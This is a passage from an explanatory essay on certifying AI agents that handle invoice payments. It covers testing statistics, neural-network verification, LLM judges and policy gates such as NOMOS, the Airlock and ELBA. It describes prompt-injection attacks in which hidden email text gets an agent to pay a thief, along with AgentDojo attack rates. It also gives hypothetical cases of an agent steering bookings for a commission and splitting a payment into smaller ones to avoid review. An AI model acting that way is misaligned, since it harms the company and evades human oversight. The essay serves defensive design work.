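Rule C2 assumes that a procedure gives one result for each starting state and input. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the software usually picks among them at random, so one invoice can lead to many postings. Reviewers would have to show that all of them are valid or accept some probability of a bad one. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to make the software always pick the most probable token, reduces the variation but may not remove it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran each prompt three times on five models at temperature zero. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, depending on the model.

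A learned policy is harder to recertify after an update than ordinary code. When a programmer edits a payment program, a reviewer can read the edited lines and recheck whatever depends on them. A new version of a model may differ in every weight, and reviewers can't tell from the weights which invoices it will treat differently. They have to gather all their evidence again, often on the model provider's schedule.

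### No failures in 300,000 trials

Reviewers who can't read the rules can still test the model. Suppose it posts a fraction *p* of invoices wrongly, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

After a clean run, the company wants to know how high *p* could still plausibly be. The usual convention rules out any *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value at which *(1 − p)ⁿ* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

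*p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a company that posts a million invoices a year.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Bad postings a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would then need about 470,000 trials in total to get back to 1 in 100,000. Somebody also has to know the right answer to each trial. 300,000 invoices are nearly four months of work for this company, and the provider may release a new version of the model before the test ends.

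The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the 300,000 invoices come from 200 suppliers, each with its own template, and the model's errors depend only on the template, the company has run 200 independent trials. The upper limit is then 1.5%.

One success on an invoice also doesn't show that the model will handle the same invoice correctly next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, and reached 100% when one success in repeated tries was enough. The models could do the tasks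 but didn't do them every time, and C2 requires a correct result every time.

The researchers built the groups around questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models probably fail less often on routine invoices than on this test. The test is still relevant because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and many invoices arrive as scans. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

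### Why a thief breaks the bound

The rule of three applies only to invoices that come from the same mix as the test invoices. It bounds the average failure rate over that mix, but C5 is about the worst case, and a thief will look for an email that fails rather than pick one at random.

Suppose one in a billion emails in the company's test mixture would make the model pay a stranger. A test with 300,000 random emails would miss all of them 99.97% of the time, and the company would conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. That conclusion is correct for ordinary mail, but a thief who finds one of the bad emails can send it repeatedly, and for those emails the failure rate may be close to 100%. Past invoices are a particularly weak test for such attacks because they may contain no hidden text.

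The company can add attacks to the test set, but then the limit covers only attacks like the ones it added. Attack success rates measured for other models also cover only attacks like the ones tested.

### Proofs about neural networks

A mathematical proof could cover the worst case. Researchers have developed ways to prove statements about a neural network for every input in a region, without trying the inputs one by one. They choose a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel, and a set of bad outputs, such as every wrong label. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no input in the region leads to a bad output.

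Most verifiers work out the range of values that each layer of the network can produce. For example, a tiny network might take an input *x* between 0 and 1, copy it into two neurons, and output the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the output stays below 0.6.

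The verifier can then split the region. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, both neurons are also between 0 and 0.5, so the output is between −0.5 and 0.5. The same bounds hold when *x* is between 0.5 and 1. The output stays below 0.6 in both halves, which proves the statement. The best current tools calculate tighter ranges and choose better splits, but follow the same plan.

The number of splits can grow very quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this kind of verification is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst cases. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, meaning that what they prove is true, but they may fail to prove some true claims.

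The annual competition VNN-COMP shows how far the tools have come. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and were tested on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 sets. In 2026, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Two researchers had Claude Code write the second-place tool in two months.

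These are good results on much smaller networks than a language model, as the table shows.

| Network | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the right one of two classes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten properties of its advice, for given ranges of five measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel |
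| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |
| Open language models that Wadhwa and colleagues studied | 4–70 billion | (not in the competition) |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because today's language models are also transformers. The largest language model in the table has nearly a million times as many parameters as these small vision transformers, which are also simplified, with two or three layers and changes to the standard design that make proofs easier. VGGNet16 is far bigger, but its problem set dates from 2022, so the largest network hasn't grown since then. Proofs can also take too long on modest networks. When Kaulen ran the winning tool on six image classifiers for up to 1,000 seconds per problem, it left 5% of the 60,000 problems unsolved, and 14% of those for the worst classifier.

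Researchers are trying to extend such proofs to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds layer by layer for transformers up to the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. But its method covers only a limited range of changes around one input and has to approximate some of the calculations. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), work on large models has mostly turned to other guarantees, such as those about the software around a model or its average behaviour over a set of prompts.

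The kind of property matters as much as the size. Most of the competition's image problems test whether similar inputs get the same answer. That may be the wrong property to prove for invoices, because two emails can differ in one digit of an account number and the model should post one and reject the other. A more useful property would cover the company's whole ledger and any email. The competition includes properties this broad, but for small control systems. One set tests whether a safety condition holds for every possible state, where each state is described by two to six numbers.

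The sentence filter comes closest to the invoice problem. It flags requests that a chatbot has to handle carefully, such as a user asking whether it is a robot. But a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that reads them. If the company built its invoice check this way, a thief could attack the unverified language model instead.

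The verifiers are programs too, and they make mistakes. In 2026, the winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Bounding the answers to one email

Wadhwa and colleagues don't try to cover all inputs. Their tool, BEAVER, takes one prompt and calculates limits on the probability that a language model's answer passes a check. It works like this:

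1. BEAVER starts with an empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. It picks the most probable answer, finished or unfinished, that it hasn't yet dealt with.
3. If the answer is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds all these longer answers to its list.
4. If the answer is finished, BEAVER applies the check and records whether it passed.
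5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every remaining answer is less probable than a chosen limit.

For the €4,800 invoice, the check might be that the posting uses the account number in the master file. Suppose the search has so far found passing answers with a total probability of 96% and failing answers with a total of 1%, leaving 3% unexplored. The chance that the posting passes the check is then certainly between 96% and 99%. Random sampling could give only a statistical estimate and might miss the rare failures.

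The BEAVER paper tested its method on five open models, checking for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method. Using a random sample from a collection of adversarial prompts, the paper concluded with 95% confidence that, for each model and task, at least 42% of the collection was risky.

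This comes much closer to meeting C2 for a model whose answers vary, because it covers the whole range of answers to an email. It doesn't satisfy C5, because each new email needs a new calculation. It also requires the probability of every next token, so it suits open models, or developers testing their own models, better than companies that rent a model.

### A second model as the judge

The company could instead use a second model to judge the first. The judge reads the company's written policy and the record of what the posting model did, then decides whether the posting was acceptable. This is quick and can handle questions that no formal check covers. But the judge's certificate is worth little if rewording the policy without changing its meaning could change the verdict.

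Weng and colleagues tested this with general safety policies. Their judges read records of AI agents at work and classified each as safe or unsafe. The researchers then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from". Three people reviewed a sample of 500 rewordings, and all three had to agree that each one kept the meaning. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the judge's verdict changed when the prompt stayed the same.

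| Judge | Disagreement when nothing changed | Extra changes after rewording | Share of all changes that happened on clear cases after mere rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none | 31% |

The judges' verdicts depended on the policy's content. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But moving the exceptions to the start of the policy, without changing them, also altered 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its normal variation. In one case, the judge classified an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request as unsafe three times in a row, then as safe after the exceptions were moved, although none of them applied.

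GPT-5.6 Sol, the only leading model in the test, was no more likely to change its verdict after a rewording than after a repeat. This suggests that stronger judges are less sensitive to wording. The model still changed its verdict on 6.3% of repeats, and nearly a third of its changed verdicts were on cases that people found clear. Human raters had disagreed on half of the records from the main benchmark, so a judge would probably be more consistent on ordinary postings.

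A good result may not carry over to another policy either. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under the researchers' first policy and the most affected under their second. The company would therefore have to test the judge on its own payment policy and retest it whenever the policy or the judge changed.

A judge can still help with testing, because people can't easily check 300,000 postings. If it randomly misses half of the bad ones, the upper limit after a clean run doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, which is tolerable. But if it misses every bad posting of one kind, more trials won't reveal them. Models tend to share mistakes, so a judge is most likely to miss errors that come from the posting model's blind spots. The judge is also a learned policy, so using its verdict as a certificate would require certifying the judge too.

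### Companies never certified their clerks

One reply is that companies have never certified their clerks either. Nobody has a full specification of a clerk or tests one on every possible invoice. Clerks give different answers on different days, and some fall for forged invoices. If companies can keep their books with these clerks, a model that makes fewer mistakes should be acceptable too.

The reply is right about clerks, but it doesn't justify making the model a TP. Clark and Wilson certified programs, not people. They constrained people by giving them access only to certain programs and by separating duties. A clerk can't edit the ledger, and only proposes an entry to a program that checks it. Anyone who wants to treat a model like a clerk should therefore make it a user:

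- The model has its own login, and its access triples let it record invoices but not release payments.
- Whatever it submits is unconstrained data, which a certified program must validate or reject.
- Someone else approves the payment.
- The model can't change the programs or the list of permissions.

This arrangement restores the guarantee that the ledger stays valid, because every change again comes from a certified program. The model may misread an invoice or follow a thief's instructions, but the program still rejects an entry that breaks its conditions. Reviewers specify and certify only the program, and they don't have to repeat that work when the provider updates the model. Koomullil proposes the same division for agents in general: the model proposes an action, and a small verified program decides whether to allow it.

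The company gives up some of the model's benefit because someone has to write and certify a program for each kind of change the model may make. That is reasonable for recording invoices but hard when a supplier offers a choice between a credit note and a replacement. An approver also has to spend time on some payments, because a second model that shares the first one's weaknesses can't replace a person for all of them.

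The arrangement also leaves the model's judgement uncertified. If the model records €4,800 of office chairs as repairs, the ledger balances and the supplier gets the right amount, but the company's accounts are wrong. Clerks make the same mistake, but a clerk can be asked about it, can learn from it, and risks losing the job over a deliberate one. The threat of dismissal or prosecution does not deter a model, so the company has to make a named person responsible for what the model submits.

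Under rule E3, the system authenticates the account but not the model behind it. After an update, the new model keeps all the permissions the old one had earned, like a new clerk using the old clerk's password. It would be safer to tie each login to a particular model version and to start each new version with low limits.

Testing is more useful for setting those limits than for certifying a TP. If a new version has recorded 3,000 invoices without an error, its rate of ordinary mistakes is probably below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the company lets it trigger payments of up to €500 without approval, so that the €4,800 invoice would go to a person. Ordinary mistakes should then cost at most €0.50 per payment on average, or up to €500,000 over a million payments.

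A thief can make the real failure rate much higher than the rate measured in tests, so the company also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the failure rate. If the payment program stops after €5,000 of unapproved payments in a day, a thief can take at most that much a day through this route, whatever the model does.

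## Checking each output instead of the model

If the company treats the model as a user, it has to certify only the programs that check the model's submissions, but it needs a checking program for each kind of change. Clark and Wilson wanted to move as much of this work as possible from certification to enforcement. Proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, is one way to do this. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier, because a faulty proof fails the check.

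The method works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a bank transfer of €12,480 paid some of 40 open invoices. There are about a trillion combinations, but if a model names three invoices, a program only has to add three numbers. A matching sum doesn't prove that the model chose the right invoices, though, because another combination may also come to €12,480.

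### From a written policy to a gate

Reddy and colleagues wrote their airline gates by hand. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, instead have a language model draft rules from a written policy, and ordinary software checks the drafts before a gate enforces them. Their compiler has four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared. It does this five times.
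3. A program checks every candidate against the available tools and their arguments, and a vote drops rules that most of the five attempts did not produce.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the reservation is in basic economy. Step 3 checks that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that it takes a reservation number, which the gate needs to look up the cabin class.

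Many of the rules the model drafted could not have worked. For example, one clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Step 3 repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy. With every check turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked.

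The finished gate doesn't call a model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't create an approval by claiming there was one.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks, measured against a separate set of handwritten rules. Part of the airline result comes from the agent making only a third as many changes. It still completed more of the airline tasks, and retail success did not change significantly.

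The researchers also wrote a one-page security policy for each part of AgentDojo, which has none of its own, and compiled rules from it.

| | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Tasks completed without attack, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

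The gate made the agent almost useless on Slack because the main rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user named. Many ordinary Slack tasks involve forwarding a link that the agent found in a message, and the rules block this just as they would block an attack.

A similar problem arises in a banking task that asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, because the account number appears only in that file. Progent, which the researchers ran on the same tasks, let the attacker's account through in three runs, because it derives its policy from the user's request and the request named no account. The NOMOS gate blocked the attacker every time, but it also blocked the genuine payment. A company with a supplier master file could avoid this by having the gate look up the account there.

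The banking rule also allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent followed the attacker's order to pay one of these known payees. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments totaled $41,250. An attacker might also get into the history by first sending the victim a small payment, which AgentDojo's attacks can't do.

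### Rules that work but are wrong

Step 3 shows that a rule can operate, but not that it matches the policy. For example, a telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that passed every check in step 3 but blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through the gate and found that the rule was too strict. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. The company could replay last year's payments in the same way and examine every genuine payment that the gate refuses. This finds rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too loose.

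A wrong rule can also match the rules used to test it. The basic-economy rule blocks customers who want to keep their flights and pay for a better cabin, although the policy allows this. The handwritten rules used for testing contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found it by reviewing individual refusals.

An outside reviewer could not fully certify this gate, because the researchers' company, Corners, has not released the implementation. The researchers did publish every rule they enforced, along with their handwritten rules and sample logs. A reader can see that a payment rule depends on whether the recipient is "unknown", but not the code that decides this.

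### A proof with every action

Koomullil's certificates apply the same division to each action. People write a precondition and a postcondition for every tool. For the €4,800 payment, the precondition might be that the account matches the master file and that the purchase order still has at least €4,800 unpaid. The postcondition might be that the bank balance and the debt to the supplier have both fallen by €4,800. The certificate contains the action, the state before and after it, and proofs that both conditions hold. The programming language Lean checks every step of these proofs by computer.

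Each certificate must start from the state where the previous one ended, so a valid chain covers the whole task. This resembles Clark and Wilson's induction argument, except that the computer checks the steps actually taken, and reviewers don't have to judge a program for every possible starting state. But a bank transfer's postcondition can only be checked after the money has moved, so the precondition has to provide the protection.

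Conditions of this kind can cover which data an agent may use, how much it may spend, which tools and destinations are forbidden, whether an action fits the task so far, and whether the log is complete. Koomullil also lists what the proofs in his wider system assume, from most to least trustworthy:

- Lean's basic logical rules
- standard mathematics that nobody has yet proved in Lean in the required form
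- cryptographic assumptions, such as that two files won't share a digest
- judgements by models or people, such as that one sentence supports another

Further work could remove the second and third kinds, but not the last. The action certificates don't need to assume any of these explicitly, but they still depend on whether people wrote the right conditions.

He tested this by sending 18 unsafe file operations straight to the gate, so that the agent's own caution could not affect the result. The gate blocked 12, while a list of forbidden command patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six legitimate operations that changed or deleted files. The six unsafe operations that the gate allowed satisfied every written condition. Five were deletions within a limit of five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no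 condition about age.

### Stating the goal and leaving the proof to the agent

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), people write a contract that states the conditions that must always be true, and they don't have to write a precondition for each action. The agent has to prove that its next action keeps those conditions true. A program called the Airlock stands between the agent and its tools, works out the statement that the agent must prove, and checks the proof before the tool runs.

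The statement depends on three things: the contract *C*, the agent's view *v* of the current state, and a model *D* of the tool, which lists every state that could arise while the tool runs. For input *i*, the agent must prove that in every state *s* that satisfies *C* and fits *v*,

*D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) is true for every such s′*

The first part prevents a call that the model doesn't cover from passing merely because the model lists no bad outcome for it.

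Suppose the company's contract limits payments to €20,000 a month, including fees, and the agent has already spent €15,100. It is about to pay the €4,800 invoice, and according to the model of the payment tool, the fee is at most €50. The total can't exceed €19,950, so the agent can prove that the payment is safe. If the fee could be €150, the total might reach €20,050 and no proof would exist. Nobody has to set a limit for each payment, and the agent can make the payments in any order.

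The method also works when the agent serves somebody else's interests. In the researchers' example, a family uses a travel agency's agent, which tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The hotel has no rating at first, then receives a 5, and asking again returns the same 5. Without proof that the hotel meets the contract, the Airlock blocks the booking and doesn't need to detect the agent's motive. In the same way, it blocks a planted request to email a passport to a stranger.

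Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds even if the agent is malicious. Their result assumes that the proof checker is sound, the agent cannot bypass the Airlock, and the tool models are accurate. If the bank charges €150 but the charge in the tool model is €50, the company will exceed its limit even though the agent's proof is valid. The researchers recommend recording who is responsible for each assumption and what evidence supports it.

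The paper does not test whether agents can do useful work with the Airlock. No general method can find a proof for every true statement, so the Airlock may refuse a safe action because the agent could not prove it safe. The state may also change while the agent looks for a proof. The agent can allow for a certain number of changes in advance, but if more occur, it has to start again.

### Programs that the agent writes for itself

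An agent that writes a script to record 300 invoices has created a new transformation procedure that nobody has certified. Clark and Wilson's rules would not allow the script to change the ledger. If a person had to certify every such script, the company would lose much of the benefit of having an agent that can program.

The system in *L3M* requires a person to approve build scripts, which can run arbitrary commands. It computes a digest of each script, the files the script includes and the other scripts it calls, and stores the digest where no agent can change it. After any edit, the script won't run until a person approves it again. The agent also can't supply arguments when it runs the script. The approval therefore covers exactly the text the person was shown, but it doesn't guarantee that the person read it carefully.

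The second way needs no approval. The agent can write a small Lean program and add it to its own tools if the program passes automatic checks. The program must declare which kinds of access it uses, such as reading files or using the network, and can use no others. It runs with permissions the agent already has, which the paper sums up as "Capability grows; authority does not". For example, an agent that may read invoices but not pay them could write a program to total 300 of them, but not one to pay them.

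These checks cover what a program may reach, not whether its results are right. The paper proves properties of individual checks but only argues that the checks work together, and it states that "nothing says a patch is correct". A program that adds up the tax wrongly would pass. Passing the checks therefore satisfies only part of what Clark and Wilson require, and the program's output should reach the ledger only through a certified procedure.

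Zhou and colleagues put more of the policy into the check on the program. Their system, ELBA, makes the agent write in Haskell, a language in which the type of a program shows what kinds of outside action it can take. The compiler rejects a program of the wrong type before it runs. For the invoices, a developer could give the agent these two functions:

```
lookupAccount :: SupplierName -> PayIO (Trusted Account)
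pay           :: Trusted Account -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

The first function takes a supplier's name and returns an account from the master file, marked as trusted. The second, `pay`, accepts only a trusted account. The agent's code has no other way to create a trusted account, so a program that takes the thief's number from the email and passes it to `pay` doesn't compile. The agent can still sort, filter and calculate freely. If its program calls another agent, the same type restrictions apply to that agent's code.

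The type shows that an account came from the master file, but, as with CaMeL, the email can still influence which approved supplier gets paid. ELBA can catch this with information-flow labels from an existing Haskell library, which checks them while the program runs. Under the library's low-water mark rule, reading the email blocks the payment. To avoid the block, the agent can have a separate computation read the email and then pass on the labelled result without reading it, much as FIDES does with variables.

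The researchers tested ELBA on the Slack part of AgentDojo with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. All four models resisted every standard attack even without the policies, so the researchers forced any subagent that read an attacker's text to follow its instructions. Without the policies, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

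### Which failures the checker stops

Suppose the company combines the best parts of these designs. Its checker approves a payment only if the account matches the one in the master file for the supplier on the purchase order, the payment does not exceed the amount still unpaid on that order, and the warehouse has recorded a delivery. The same certified program then updates both balances in the ledger.

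| What happens | Checker's response |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in the email supplies a thief's account | Refuses |
| The model enters €48,000 instead of €4,800 | Refuses |
| The model pays the same invoice twice | Refuses the second payment |
| The warehouse has no record of a delivery | Refuses |
| A clerk has already copied the thief's account into the master file | Accepts |
| Somebody recorded a delivery that never arrived | Accepts |
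| The goods arrived, but nobody needed them | Accepts |
| The supplier really has changed banks | Refuses a genuine payment |
| The model overlooks the invoice | Has nothing to check |

The checker stops the first four failures no matter which model the company uses or how badly that model behaves. The next two get past it because the records are false.

Unneeded goods are a different problem, because no record shows whether goods were useful. The company could require a manager to sign a statement that they were, and the checker could look for the signature, but the manager would be making the judgement. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that for such questions the parties agree on a fixed model and prompt, and treat its recorded answer as correct. The decision then depends on a learned policy again, and the researchers note that a hotel, for example, could write its description to get a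 good rating from the model.

Even rules about recorded facts can miss what people meant. A travel contract may require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can satisfy it with a useless trip. If the company has a person review every payment above €500, an agent can avoid review by paying the €4,800 in ten payments of €480. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using a model to look for outcomes that satisfy the contract but nobody would want, so that people can correct the wording before they sign.

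The last two rows show that a checker can't supply the right action after refusing a wrong one. When the supplier changes banks, a person has to confirm the new account, or the supplier goes unpaid. The Airlock can carry out a fallback the parties chose in advance, such as refunding the client if the agent misses the deadline, but the job would still be unfinished. For overlooked invoices, the company could have ordinary software send a clerk any invoice still unpaid after 20 days. The software would have to get its list from the mail server, because the agent's list would leave out the invoices it had missed.
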